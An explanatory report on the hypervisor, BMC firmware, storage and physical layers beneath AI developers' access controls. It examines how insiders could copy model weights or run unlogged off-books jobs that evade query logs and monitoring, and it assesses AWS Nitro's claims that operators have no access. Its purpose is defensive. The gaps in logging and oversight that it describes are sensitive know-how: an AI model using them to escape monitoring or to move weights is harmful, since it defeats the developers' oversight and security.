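# Hypervisor, firmware, console and physical access beneath the software access controls of AI developers

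## The layers beneath a model's permission checks, and who runs them

A trained AI model such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT consists of a very large collection of learned numbers, called the model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, therefore restrict who may copy the weights and who may run the model. They do much of this in software. An employee logs in, the system checks what that person may use, a colleague may have to approve the request, and the system logs the queries. These are called application-level controls because the application through which staff and customers use the model enforces them.

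The application runs on several infrastructure layers: a job scheduler, an operating system, often a hypervisor, then storage, firmware, a network and the physical machines. Each layer needs administrators, who must have some power over it to do their work. Some work for the developer, and many work for a cloud provider, a data-center operator or a hardware supplier. An infrastructure insider is anyone with this kind of legitimate access.

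Application-level controls can refuse or record only what passes through the application. It is therefore unclear what an insider could do through the infrastructure beneath it, and who would notice. Specialists disagree about how large the problem is. Some think that whoever controls a lower layer effectively controls everything above it. Others reply that a well-built cloud shuts out its own operators, or that models can stay encrypted even while they run. Still others would leave the most privileged insiders out of scope for now.

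### Copying the weights and running the model unseen

A developer cannot regain control of a model once a thief has copied its weights. The weights are worth stealing because they embody the data, computing power and engineering that went into training, according to a report on securing them by RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organization that interviewed 32 experts. To use them, a thief needs only the model's architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into, and enough computing power to run the model. The thief might infer the architecture from the weights themselves. RAND put the price of the computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), or under five dollars for a million tokens, the length of several novels. Frontier weights fill terabytes, however, so the developer has some chance of noticing or blocking the transfer.

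An insider can run the model on the developer's own machines without authorization or a query log, leaving the weights in place. This is off-books compute use, because the job appears in no approved record. The job may be inference (giving questions or tasks to a finished model) or training, for example to produce a private version that refuses less or favors one person's interests. RAND's report covers only the theft, copying and mimicry of weights, so it does not address this harm.

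Copying a model and using it off the books call for different defenses. A limit on how much data may leave a building makes copying harder but doesn't prevent off-books jobs inside it. A record of every job on the cluster would expose off-books use, but it could miss a storage administrator who reads a backup without starting a job.

An insider who wants to use a model without colleagues seeing can steal a copy or run the model off the books on the developer's hardware. The developer cannot revoke, monitor or switch off a stolen copy, but the insider has to get it out, find machines to run it on, and accept that it will become outdated. Off-books use avoids these problems and gives the insider the newest model, perhaps an unreleased one, on hardware that few people could buy. However, the insider remains at risk of discovery because the job occupies chips that other teams want, and it stops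 when somebody finds it. Either route lets the insider get skilled work done without witnesses. Someone planning a fraud or a seizure of control over the company would ordinarily have to recruit other people, any of whom might object or report it. A capable model can replace some of those people, and both routes avoid the query log that would let a colleague discover how the insider was using it.

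In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic set a target of having "comprehensive, centralized records" of all its critical AI development activities by January 1, 2027, and of using AI to search them for concerning behavior by insiders, both human and AI. This was still a target in October 2026, which suggests that the company's records had gaps.

### One query, from login to chip

An OpenAI researcher who wants to query an unreleased model first has to log in. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*, a news summary of what the company disclosed in 2024, OpenAI used Microsoft's Azure Entra ID to authenticate its staff and spot anomalies. So even the top layer of the stack depended partly on another company's service.

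The permission check comes next. OpenAI built its own tool for it, AccessManager, which gives researchers and developers temporary access to only what their work requires. OpenAI's job notice *Engineering Manager, Identity & Access Platform* describes a plan to make routine access automatic and to tie sensitive access to its context, with a time limit and a person accountable for it. The company also wants to replace "broad standing privilege" with narrower grants and to make "break-glass" access, which skips the normal steps in an emergency, exceptional. The wording implies that some staff still held broad standing privileges when OpenAI wrote the notice.

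If the check succeeds, her question goes to the inference service, the software that runs the model, and a query log typically records her account, the time, the model and often the text. Monitoring software may also examine the exchange. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published in August 2026, describes one such system. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to more elaborate automated investigators, which can alert staff. Earlier monitoring concentrated on the workloads OpenAI considered riskiest and did not cover all inference and training runs in which models used tools. For any model at least as capable as one named Sol, the new rules require monitoring of all reinforcement-learning training and evaluations that involve tools. They also require monitoring of all tool-using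 inference with Astra, a stronger model. OpenAI estimated the overhead at about 20 percent of the computing power used by the monitored workloads.

This kind of monitoring is part of the software that runs the model. A rule that approved workloads must use it binds only people who ask for approval, so it does not cover off-books jobs, which are run without asking.

Beneath the inference service, a scheduler assigns work to servers. OpenAI uses Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many computers. Maginative lists role-based permissions and admission policies among OpenAI's safeguards there, along with approval by more than one person for infrastructure changes. On each server, the operating system starts programs, allots memory and controls files. Rented cloud servers often have a hypervisor below the operating system. The last layer is the accelerator, a chip built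 for the arithmetic of AI, such as one of Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's TPUs. It holds the model's weights in its memory while it computes the answer.

The researcher's name and her question normally appear together only near the top of this path. The scheduler handles a job under an account, which often belongs to a service rather than a person. The operating system runs a program, and the accelerator multiplies numbers.

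### What lies below and alongside

A hypervisor is software that divides one physical machine into several virtual machines and controls their memory and devices. Chandramouli (2018), in *Security Recommendations for Server-based Hypervisor Platforms*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts its work into five functions:

- it keeps the virtual machines apart in processor and memory;
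- it decides which of them may use which device;
- in some designs it executes certain commands for them directly;
- it manages their lives, which includes starting, pausing and monitoring them, moving them between hosts and taking snapshots;
- it provides for its own configuration and updates.

A snapshot is a saved copy of a virtual machine at a given moment, and it can include the contents of memory. Administrators copy, create and move virtual machines through a management console that runs with special privileges. They use these powers every day, for instance to move customers off a failing server. However, someone who can copy a virtual machine may also be able to copy the model weights in it, and someone who can create one has somewhere to run an unauthorized job.

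Firmware is low-level software stored in a device that starts it and controls its hardware before the operating system loads. Every server contains firmware in its main board, accelerators, drives and network cards, and suppliers write much of this code. *System Software Engineer, BMC and Manageability*, an OpenAI vacancy that Khosla Ventures reposted in 2025, describes a post in which outside vendors develop firmware and the OpenAI engineer sets requirements, reviews what they deliver and connects the monitoring software to the company's fleet management. OpenAI also develops firmware itself, and its *Networking Operating System Firmware Engineer* vacancy advertises a post covering network equipment.

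The "BMC" in that vacancy is the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on a server's main board that lets administrators control the server remotely. CISA (2023), the US government's cybersecurity agency, notes that it runs separately from the operating system and works even when the server is shut down. Large data centers depend on it because staff cannot walk to a rack each time one of many thousands of machines hangs. Administrators also usually get console access through the BMC, which lets them control a server directly, as if seated at its keyboard and screen. According to iTnews' *CISA, NSA urge companies to harden up their BMC firmware*, the controller monitors sensors and start-up firmware and lets an administrator restart the host and read its logs.

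In joint guidance, the US National Security Agency and CISA warned that the firmware of baseboard management controllers (BMCs) is "highly privileged" (NSA, 2023). An intruder who controlled it could disable a server's start-up protections and alter data on attached storage. The agencies observed that organizations often neglect to secure it. They were concerned about outside attackers, but an administrator with legitimate BMC access already has the access those attackers are trying to gain.

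Storage holds the finished weights, the checkpoints (copies that engineers save at intervals during training) and the backups of both. It is outside the path a query takes, so a person can maintain it without ever sending the model a question. Encrypting the stored files helps protect them from that person to the extent that somebody else holds the keys. The network connects storage to servers and servers to one another, and the building supplies power, cooling and locked doors.

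In large installations the duties usually divide roughly as follows.

| Layer | What it is for | Who administers it, and for whom they work | Record it normally keeps | Bearing on the two harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login and permission check | Establishes who is asking and what they may use | Identity and security staff of the developer | Logins, grants, approvals | Guards against both, for requests that pass through it |
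| Inference service and query log | Runs the model on each request | Engineers of the developer; also the cloud provider's where it resells the model | Account, time, model, often the text | Main record of use; little trace of copying |
| Job scheduler | Assigns jobs to machines | Cluster engineers of the developer or cloud provider | Job, account, machines, duration | Mainly unlogged use |
| Operating system | Runs programs, controls files and memory | System administrators, mostly the developer's | Logins, programs started, errors | Both |
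| Hypervisor | Divides a machine into virtual machines | Cloud provider's engineers | Creation, moves and snapshots of virtual machines | Both |
| Device firmware | Starts and controls each device | Supplier writes it; developer or provider installs it | Versions, faults | Both, indirectly |
| Storage and backups | Keeps weights and checkpoints | Storage administrators of the developer or provider | File reads and writes, if someone has switched this on | Mainly copying |
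| BMC | Remote control of a server | Hardware operations staff of the provider, data-center operator or developer | Remote sessions, power events, sensor readings | Both |
| Network | Moves data between machines and out of the site | Network engineers of the developer or provider | Connections and volumes, rarely content | Copying; also hints of large jobs |
| Building | Power, cooling, physical entry | Data-center operator and its contractors | Badge entries, video, power draw | Copying, through removal of equipment; power draw as a trace of use |

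The column on records describes what such systems can ordinarily produce, but whether anyone keeps or reads those records depends on the site. OpenAI asks applicants for its management-plane team, which works on the systems that control servers from outside, to be able to diagnose faults using baseboard management controller (BMC) journals and other logs. Engineers who read a journal to find a faulty power supply are not looking for an unapproved job.

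The records also belong to different companies. To reconstruct an off-the-books job, an investigator might need to match timestamps across the developer's scheduler log, the cloud provider's record of virtual machines and the building operator's power readings. The person who administers a layer can often change its logging, unless the records go promptly to a system that someone else controls.

### Rented clouds, bare metal and "own" data centers

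In a rented cloud, the provider owns the building and the machines and runs everything up to and including the hypervisor. The developer controls its virtual machine from the operating system up. Anthropic, for example, relies on three main cloud suppliers: Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, citing the company's stock-market prospectus). It spreads work across them with its own scheduling software, which chooses among four families of chips. It has committed more than $100 billion to Amazon alone over a decade (Fortune, 2026).

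The suppliers are also Anthropic's investors, customers and competitors, and Anthropic told prospective shareholders that these suppliers might "gain insight" into its business and computing needs. This is a commercial concern, not a claim that cloud staff can read model weights. Amazon also sells Claude to its own business customers through its Bedrock service, so for those queries Amazon's role extends to the application.

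Bare metal is a physical server that a customer rents or runs without a provider's hypervisor between the customer and the hardware. CoreWeave rents out clusters of bare-metal GPU machines. Customers assign jobs to them through Kubernetes, and CoreWeave looks after the hardware. Bare metal removes one group of outsiders, the provider's hypervisor administrators, but the developer's own staff must then do more of the work of securing the machine from its first instruction onward. Anthropic has advertised for an engineer to do this on its bare-metal infrastructure. The duties run from firmware and BMCs up to the operating system and include attestation, a signed statement from hardware about which firmware and software it is running. A provider that owns the server may still control the BMC, and its technicians can still open the case.

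Google comes closest to owning everything, since it develops the Gemini models, designs the TPU chips and operates a cloud. Elsewhere, a developer's "own" data center may belong to another company or be run by one. Forlini reports that in Anthropic's direct buildout, called Anthropic Direct, partners will secure the land, power and facilities and handle ongoing management of the data centers, while Anthropic leases the computing capacity. *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them* (Dina, 2026) describes a similar venture, Theseus Infrastructure, which will develop and operate data centers for Anthropic's sole use and lease them to the company. The Singaporean investor GIC and funds of Macquarie Asset Management will own Theseus. An earlier project, which Anthropic (2025) announced with the infrastructure company Fluidstack, includes custom-built sites in Texas and New York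 and about 800 permanent jobs. A dedicated site removes other tenants from the machines, but the people who run the building may still work for another company.

OpenAI does more of the work with its own employees. Its Stargate program builds very large AI campuses, and OpenAI's *Hardware Operations Technical Program Manager* says that the Stargate team designs, deploys and operates the infrastructure. The hardware operations group in OpenAI's *Datacenter Hardware Operations Technician Lead, Industrial Compute* still works with outside "infrastructure partners" to keep the machines running, and OpenAI's *CPU Storage Tech Lead* lists chip vendors and makers of servers and storage among the Stargate teams' partners. In a 2025 document on its partnerships with governments, OpenAI named insider threats, the supply chain and physical security as risks that its model security has to address.

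Job notices are weak evidence of how a company actually divides its duties, but they are among the few public signs of who handles which equipment. Anthropic's notices are consistent with its leases. According to the notices, one manager oversees the third parties who deliver, install, test and maintain servers and network equipment, and another oversees the contractors who look after electrical switchgear and cooling. The technician who replaces a failed part in a server that runs Claude may therefore work for a contractor, in a building that a second company manages and a third owns.

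## The view that infrastructure access outranks software controls

A permission check is software that runs on a machine. Some people who study the security of model weights conclude that whoever controls that machine has more power over the model than the check does. They accept that a check stops employees who log in and request a model they aren't allowed to use, and that most employees have no other way to reach it. But on this view, the check doesn't protect against someone who can reach the model through the machine without making a request.

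### The dependence argument

The argument has four premises:

1. A permission check or query log governs only the requests that pass through the software that contains it.
2. That software depends on the layers beneath it to run it faithfully. It gets its files, memory and processor time from them, and from the inside it has little means of telling whether they are behaving as they should.
3. A model cannot answer questions from a file encrypted in the ordinary way. The server has to decrypt the weights first, so encryption at rest (the encryption of stored files) does not help while the weights are in use.
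4. Each layer beneath the application needs administrators with the power to repair, copy, move or restart what runs there.

On this view, some administrators can reach readable weights, or start a job, without going through the permission check. That follows only if people who can maintain a layer can also read the data passing through it. The two powers usually go together unless the system is designed to separate them. Amazon says its Nitro servers do this, and supporters of confidential computing want the weights to stay encrypted even during use.

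*Security Guidelines for Storage Infrastructure* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), supports the premise that software controls depend on the systems beneath them. It warns that compromised storage software can return wrong data to the programs that rely on it, misreport the state of snapshots and security settings, and remove encryption. A program that checks whether encryption is on relies on information from the same storage system it is checking. In his earlier guide to hypervisors, Chandramouli prefers security monitoring that runs outside the virtual machine it watches, because an attack on the operating system inside could disable a tool running there. A permission check inside the virtual machine has the same weakness.

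Chandramouli and Hibbard advise organizations not to make storage encryption the main protection for the confidentiality of sensitive data. They note that it typically protects data only while the data sit on the storage system, and that the data become readable whenever something accesses them. When an inference server starts, for example, it obtains the key, decrypts the file of model weights and loads them into the accelerators, where a readable copy remains for as long as the server takes queries. A popular model runs around the clock on many servers, so there are always readable copies somewhere.

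### Hypervisor administrators

Chandramouli's guide treats everything inside a virtual machine, including its operating system, as untrusted, and treats the core of the hypervisor and the hardware under it as trusted. This makes sense for his readers, who are security chiefs and data-center managers trying to stop one virtual machine from attacking its neighbors. But an AI developer that rents a virtual machine keeps its weights inside it and needs protection from the people who control the hypervisor and hardware. The guide largely leaves those people out, since it does not cover accounts on the host machine, login controls there, or physical access.

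Two ordinary functions show how far a hypervisor administrator's privilege can extend. Introspection lets a security tool outside a virtual machine observe the virtual machine's processor, memory and devices while it runs. Chandramouli recommends introspection as a defense, but anyone who can install such a tool may also be able to see what the virtual machine holds in memory. In live migration, the hypervisor copies a running machine's memory to a second host, briefly pauses the machine, and resumes it there.

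Migrating a virtual machine or taking a snapshot of it doesn't query the model, so neither leaves an entry in the developer's query log. The operating system inside the virtual machine may have nothing to record either. Both actions should appear in the hypervisor's management log, but in a rented cloud the provider keeps that log.

Several of Chandramouli's recommendations constrain administrators. He calls for permissions fine enough to bar an administrator from one sensitive virtual machine while letting them manage all the others on the same host. He also recommends a separate network for management traffic, secure connections for migrating virtual machines, and alerts when anyone changes a virtual machine's configuration.

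He recommends a measured launch for the hypervisor itself. As the server starts, each component computes a fingerprint of the next one before handing over control, beginning with start-up code that nobody can change. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip, stores the fingerprints and signs them on request. A verifier then compares them with known good values. If someone has tampered with the hypervisor, the fingerprints should not match.

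A measured launch only partly addresses the dependence argument. It verifies that the genuine hypervisor started, but that hypervisor includes migration, snapshot and introspection functions, which an administrator can misuse without changing any of the measured code. Limits on administrators' permissions therefore matter more against insiders than the measurements do, and in a rented cloud the provider sets those limits.

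### Firmware and the management controller

The baseboard management controller (BMC) starts working as soon as a server has power. Its firmware runs outside the operating system's control and can access all of the server's resources, according to the joint NSA and CISA guidance quoted in Industrial Cyber's *CISA, NSA release information sheet to network defenders on protecting BMCs*. Administrators use the BMC to reconfigure servers and install firmware, and a compromised BMC can expose a whole fleet of servers, according to NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*.

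A BMC account is separate from an account on the server, so someone who opens a console session through the BMC normally still has to log in to the operating system. But the BMC works beneath the protections that login relies on, which is why the agencies treat it as so sensitive.

Most BMCs do not connect to an organization's central system of user accounts. A developer could cancel an engineer's login but leave a working BMC account behind, or several technicians could share one account, which makes it hard to tell later who used it. The agencies add that the usual security tools, such as antivirus software and intrusion detection, do not help against a compromised BMC. They include even attestation by a TPM, since the chip's presence does not guarantee that anyone is measuring the BMC's firmware. An authorized administrator who uses an uncompromised BMC should still leave a trace in its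 journal, though not in the query log or the operating system's records.

The agencies' advice is mostly basic. They tell organizations to replace factory passwords, give each administrator a separate account where the product allows it, and put BMCs on their own network that only a few machines can reach. They also recommend checking for updates monthly or quarterly, inspecting the firmware for unexpected changes, and moving sensitive workloads to hardware that audits the BMC as well as the rest of the platform. They advise the same care for unused BMCs, because someone may connect them later. Most of these measures are meant to keep outsiders out, but separate accounts apply most directly to insiders because they link each session to a named person.

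For storage systems, Chandramouli and Hibbard go further and recommend that the Intelligent Platform Management Interface, a common standard for controlling servers remotely, be disabled by default and enabled only temporarily, when needed. An operator with many thousands of AI servers would find that rule burdensome. But having to enable the interface each time would give a second person a chance to approve the access, which a permanently open management channel does not.

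In June 2025 CISA for the first time listed a BMC flaw as exploited in real attacks, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. Eclypsium, the security company that had disclosed the flaw, sells protection against such weaknesses. The flaw lets attackers bypass the login, according to NVD, the US government's vulnerability database. The listing is good evidence that attackers consider this layer worth reaching and that some have reached it without permission. It is not direct evidence about insiders, who already have a login, or evidence of an attack on an AI developer, since neither source names a victim.

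Many devices besides the BMC have firmware. *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018) sets out three aims for all of them: protect firmware against unauthorized changes, detect the changes that happen anyway, and recover quickly. Owners may rarely or never update a device's firmware, as NIST observed when it announced the guidelines, so an undetected change could last for years.

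TechTarget's *How can platform firmware be protected from attacks* explains that, under the guidelines, the manufacturer authenticates a firmware update and the machine's owner authorizes its installation. An administrator acting for the owner can then install only code that the manufacturer has authenticated. This limits what a rogue administrator could do through firmware alone, but it does not limit a rogue employee of the manufacturer in the same way. One server may also need several roots of trust (components from which its security checks begin), since a disk controller, for example, can have its own processor and firmware.

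Accelerators need particular attention because they hold the weights during use. Sella Nevo directs RAND's Meselson Center and worked on its report about securing weights. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris (2024) that GPU firmware usually went unaudited, unlike much other firmware. Nevo partly blamed the rush to market for the poor state of machine-learning infrastructure. Some suppliers may have improved since 2024.

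### Storage and backups

Storage administrators allocate space, replace failing equipment and make sure lost files can be recovered, so they work with whole volumes and their copies, whatever the files contain. A developer may keep weights in live storage, a replica at another site, snapshots and backups, and a thief needs only one complete copy. The query log would not record the theft of an old backup, though the storage system's log of file access might.

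The dependence argument is weakest for encrypted storage, because a storage administrator can move and back up the weights while other people hold the keys. It applies more strongly to hypervisor administrators, who manage machines on which the weights have to be readable.

Chandramouli and Hibbard build their advice on this separation. They adopt four roles from an international standard:

- the storage administrator manages the storage system but has no access to the data or the security settings;
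- the security administrator manages accounts, encryption keys and access rules;
- the storage auditor inspects the storage configuration and fault logs without being able to change them;
- the security auditor does the same for security settings and audit logs.

They would keep sensitive information off products that offer only one or two levels of privilege, unless the organization adds equivalent controls. They also want different people to manage live data and backups, so that someone who controls one does not also control the other. They would delete obsolete replicas and snapshots, since each is another copy that could be exposed.

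Their advice on logs addresses the insider more directly. Storage systems should send log records to several external servers as events happen, because someone with access to a device can more easily alter or destroy logs kept on it. For extremely sensitive data, the logs should record access to the data as well as changes in settings. Model weights would surely qualify. They add that many organizations keep audit logs for compliance but rarely look at them, so intruders have sometimes gone unnoticed for months or years even though the logs contained the evidence.

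Equipment makers can be insiders too. Some storage systems send diagnostic data to the manufacturer, and some let the manufacturer's engineers connect remotely with administrative rights. Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend disabling these features where they aren't used. Where they are used, they recommend logging every connection and, if possible, requiring the customer's permission each time. A developer that counts only its own and its cloud provider's employees as insiders will overlook these engineers.

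The draft states that storage for AI faces the same kinds of threat as other storage, at greater scale and speed, and that the same controls apply. Those controls help only if organizations use them. NIST's *Security Guidelines for Storage Infrastructure* (2020), the edition the draft would replace, said that storage had received little security attention compared with computing and networks. The 2026 draft repeats this almost word for word.

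### Physical custody

Chandramouli and Hibbard write that most software-based controls can fail once an adversary enters the building and reaches the equipment. Technicians and contractors need that access to open racks, replace drives and circuit boards, connect diagnostic equipment and take failed parts away. Badge readers, cameras and inventories may record their work, but the model's application does not.

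The access someone gains from physical custody depends on the state of the machine. A technician who leaves with an encrypted drive has little of use without the key. A running server is harder to protect because it holds the weights in readable form, and a person beside it may have more time and fewer witnesses than a network attacker.

For physical security, the draft recommends using locked covers and cages and keeping people away from management ports. Under its advice, manufacturers should disable debugging ports before a device leaves the factory, or make them usable only after a cryptographic check. For sensitive data, organizations should keep an inventory of storage media that records where each item is and what it holds. When they dispose of equipment, they should also erase less obvious places where data can remain, such as the caches in storage arrays and network switches. Chandramouli's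 hypervisor guide excludes physical threats, so a provider could follow it in full without addressing what its technicians can do.

### At most as good as the compute provider

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote there that an AI company's weights are at most as secure as its compute providers. He was arguing that Anthropic was not meeting its own security policy. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, was among those who replied.

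Customers can use Claude in many regions of the large clouds, so the weights are presumably in many of those providers' ordinary data centers. Habryka thought it unlikely that Anthropic had cameras there, or access logs that the provider could not alter. If he was right, a team inside the provider with a senior executive's backing could get to the machines for as long as it needed. He thought such a team could extract the weights without much difficulty, though he considered an attempt unlikely. Clinton answered that Anthropic applies the same protections in cloud environments as in its other environments, and declined to discuss particular partners. An outsider cannot tell from this exchange what protects the servers.

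If infrastructure access outranks software controls, model weights can be no more secure than the least secure provider holding a readable copy. When three providers each hold one, a thief can choose which to attack. That limit may still be high. Amazon or Google may well guard its machines better than a young AI company guards its staff accounts, in which case the developer is the weaker point. The limit does not apply to a provider that holds the weights only in a form it cannot read.

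Infrastructure access also increases the number of people who could steal the weights. Nevo asked Rodriguez and Harris's listeners to imagine a chief executive who lets 50 employees read the weights and is 98 percent sure that each one won't steal them. If the employees decide independently, the chance that at least one steals the weights is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 percent. Another 50 infrastructure administrators with the same access and trustworthiness would raise that chance to about 87 percent.

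These figures are illustrative and depend heavily on the assumed level of trust. With 99.9 percent confidence in each of the original 50 people, the chance of a leak would be about 5 percent. The calculation also applies only to people who can read the weights and take them away, and critics of the thesis doubt that most administrators can.

### Reaching a machine and extracting a model

Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic raised this objection in the same discussion, pointing out that people can have authorized access to something and still be unable to exfiltrate it. He guessed, though he said he was not confident, that people who could log in to the same machines but were not authorized to read the weights would find it quite difficult to extract them. Another commenter, citing Amazon's controls, said that Habryka had confused being near a server with having access to its data.

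The objection has considerable merit. A frontier model can occupy the memory of many accelerators, so access to one component may yield only a fragment. Moving a complete copy may attract the attention of network staff who report to someone else. If an organization follows the guidance on separate duties, the person who can copy a file lacks its key, which is held by someone with no reason to touch the file. A thief would therefore need several kinds of privilege or several accomplices.

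Some of these obstacles are weaker than they look. Chandramouli and Hibbard note that end-to-end encryption makes it harder for network tools to recognize sensitive data leaving the network, although an unusual volume of traffic would still be visible. Logs do not deter theft if nobody reads them. A team at a cloud company that already runs AI models on its own hardware would have less trouble obtaining the architecture and computing power needed to run a stolen copy.

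Habryka replied that defenses against someone with unlimited access to hardware have a long history of failing, and that data-center equipment was not yet good enough to resist such an attacker. He pointed out that Anthropic had published a paper on what secure inference would require, which he read as an implicit admission that current data centers fell short. He thought a mildly sophisticated team with unlimited access to a typical rack running Claude could obtain readable weights. This is an informed opinion, but he reported no test, and a paper describing better protection does not establish how bad the existing protection is.

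The two sides were partly talking about different people. Karnofsky's doubt is most convincing for an individual, such as a storage engineer or a contractor's technician, who controls one layer while colleagues control the others. Habryka had in mind a group with an executive behind it, which could combine privileges that should be held separately and might also control the records that would expose it. Separation of duties protects against a lone insider, but it gives an outside customer much less protection against the organization that assigns the duties.

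The objection also applies only to copying the weights. Someone who secretly runs the model on the developer's hardware does not need to extract them. That person needs idle accelerators and a server that will load the weights, so the developer's own cluster engineers are better placed to do this than a contractor who replaces power supplies.

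## The view that well-built clouds leave operators no way in

Administrators can usually read the data on the systems they maintain because the systems were designed that way. Amazon says its Nitro System is designed so that they can't. The LessWrong commenter who argued against Habryka cited Nitro's controls as typical of any well-run provider. On this view, a technician standing beside a server that runs Claude has no more access to the model weights than anyone else.

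This view holds that the provider's staff have no login or command that reaches a customer's data, and that physical access to the machine wouldn't help them reach it either. The evidence is decent for the first claim but much weaker for the second.

### How Nitro takes away the administrator's login

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, rents out servers and virtual machines through EC2. Nitro is the hardware and software beneath its modern EC2 servers. The AWS engineer Anthony Liguori points out in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* that commercial hypervisors typically give administrators full access to the system. Nitro has no equivalent of a "root" user, an account with unrestricted permissions.

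To leave operators no way in, Amazon moved the management functions off the processors that run customers' work. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes a server in two parts. The main board holds the processors and the customers' virtual machines. One or more Nitro Cards, which are small computers with their own chips and firmware, handle everything that connects the server to the outside, including storage, networking and instructions from Amazon. The cards usually sit in the same case as the main board and share its power supply.

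The main card, the Nitro Controller, is the only gateway between the server and the systems Amazon uses to run its fleet. Amazon operators can only send commands from a fixed set, such as starting or stopping a virtual machine, and cannot log in to the server. The Controller logs every command and checks who sent it and whether that sender may use it.

The hypervisor is correspondingly small, with no networking software, no general-purpose file system and no shell, the program into which an administrator would type commands. According to AWS's *Passive communications design*, neither the hypervisor nor the Controller initiates communication with the rest of the network. Amazon's systems have to collect the Controller's logs because the Controller doesn't send them. Any attempt at outbound communication therefore indicates a bug or a break-in and raises an alarm.

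Nitro also checks the firmware each time a server starts:

1. The Controller begins with code in its chip's read-only memory, then measures and verifies the next stages of its own firmware.
2. If nothing has changed, a TPM makes available the keys needed to continue. If something has changed, the remaining data stay encrypted and Amazon takes the server out of service.
3. Meanwhile the Nitro Security Chip, on the main board, holds the main processors and any BMC in reset, so that they cannot run.
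4. The Controller verifies the BMC's firmware, the main board's start-up code and all other system firmware.
5. The Security Chip then releases the processors and the BMC, and the Controller loads a signed copy of the hypervisor.

This addresses much of the NSA and CISA's concern about BMCs. The Security Chip sits between the BMC and the main processors and can block traffic between them. The BMC's private connection leads to the Nitro Cards. The keys for encrypted storage and network traffic exist in readable form only in the cards' memory, which operators cannot reach.

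Under this design, AWS engineers cannot debug a subtle fault on the production server where it appears. They have to work with the customer to reproduce it on separate test hardware, an inconvenience one would expect if the restriction is real.

Amazon has also made the promise contractual. Its service terms state that its personnel have no technical means to read, copy or extract a customer's content on a Nitro machine or on an encrypted volume attached to one (AWS, 2023). A developer whose weights leaked through Amazon's staff could cite that clause but could not recover the weights.

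### What NCC Group examined

In late 2022 Amazon hired NCC Group, a British security consultancy, to review its claims about Nitro. The work ran into early 2023. Redford and Kuan (2023), in *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*, the French edition of the resulting report, assessed seven claims:

- no employee of the provider can log in to the underlying server;
- no administrative command can reach customer content there;
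- no employee can read content on the server's own storage or on encrypted volumes;
- no employee can read encrypted network traffic;
- administrative commands always require authentication and authorization;
- Amazon always logs them;
- servers run only tested, signed software that an authorized deployment service installs.

The reviewers concluded that Nitro's design supports all seven. They found no other way for operators to gain privileged access, and no emergency procedure to bypass the controls. The design also forbids operators from moving a customer's data to another machine or environment, which rules out the migration and copying that hypervisors ordinarily allow. Operators' access tokens expire quickly, and quotas limit how many machines one person can affect in a given period. The reviewers thought a malicious operator could at worst cause about as much disruption as a small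 hardware failure.

The reviewers reached these conclusions mainly through interviews with senior Nitro engineers, including the lead engineer, and through documents and shared screens. The internal documents stayed on an Amazon system, and Amazon had blacked out parts of one. The reviewers did not study the implementation in depth or run practical tests. They wrote that they could not vouch for the accuracy of what Amazon told them or confirm that the finished system matched its design.

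Their scope was also narrow. It covered the administrative commands, the people allowed to use them, and the process for developing and deploying the software behind them. It left out the hypervisor, the Nitro Cards with their firmware and software, physical security, and any general assessment of the EC2 services that send the commands.

The review is therefore good evidence that Amazon intended to exclude its operators and had a coherent design for doing so. It would probably have exposed an official back door for administrators, but it would not have exposed a programming error in the hypervisor. It also does not support the claim that physical access confers no advantage, although the commenter on LessWrong cited it for that claim.

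Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), the paper that Habryka took as an admission about current data centers, says that restrictions on operators can be hard for outsiders to verify. It then says that a third party has verified Nitro's restrictions, though "reviewed the design" would describe NCC Group's work more accurately.

### The proofs of 2026

Amazon has since strengthened the evidence on one component that NCC Group left out. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes a new part of the hypervisor that all access to a virtual machine's memory must pass through. Chong, Dockins and colleagues report about 330,000 lines of machine-checked models and proofs for it. They proved that, for the operations covered, the code behaves as specified and keeps each virtual machine's private state hidden from others and safe from alteration.

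Those operations include creating, running and shutting down virtual machines. They do not yet include managing PCI devices, which normally include plug-in accelerators, so the proofs are least complete in the area that matters most to an AI developer. The proofs also assume that the hardware and the compiler work correctly. The engine runs only on servers with Amazon's Graviton5 processor, which is newer than the accelerator servers for which Amazon first made its no-access claim.

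These are Amazon's own proofs, although a computer has checked them. Saidi says the company plans to let third parties inspect the source code and the proofs. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) lists four items as "independent validation" of Nitro's claims. Three are Amazon's own white papers and service terms, and the fourth is the 2023 NCC Group review.

### Accelerators and resold models

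Amazon also applies its claim to AI chips. AWSInsider (2024) quotes the company as saying that no employee can reach data that customers send to an accelerator, a category in which it names its own Trainium and Inferentia chips and several families of GPU servers. Wilson repeated in 2026 that the protection extends to accelerators. But none of the seven claims that NCC Group reviewed mentions accelerators, so this part rests largely on Amazon's word.

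The promise also depends on whose virtual machine holds the weights. When Anthropic rents a machine from Amazon, Nitro is meant to keep Amazon's staff out of it. But when Amazon sells Claude through Bedrock, the model runs in an account that belongs to Bedrock, so Amazon is also the customer. Shutting out the staff who run the servers doesn't by itself shut out those who run Bedrock.

Amazon built Mantle, a newer inference engine for Bedrock, to exclude that group too. According to AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, operators cannot sign in to its machines, which have no remote shells or serial consoles. Software updates need a valid signature before deployment, and the services that handle model weights produce attestation measurements. AWS's *Try the new console experience in Amazon Bedrock* lists GPT and Claude models among those available through Mantle.

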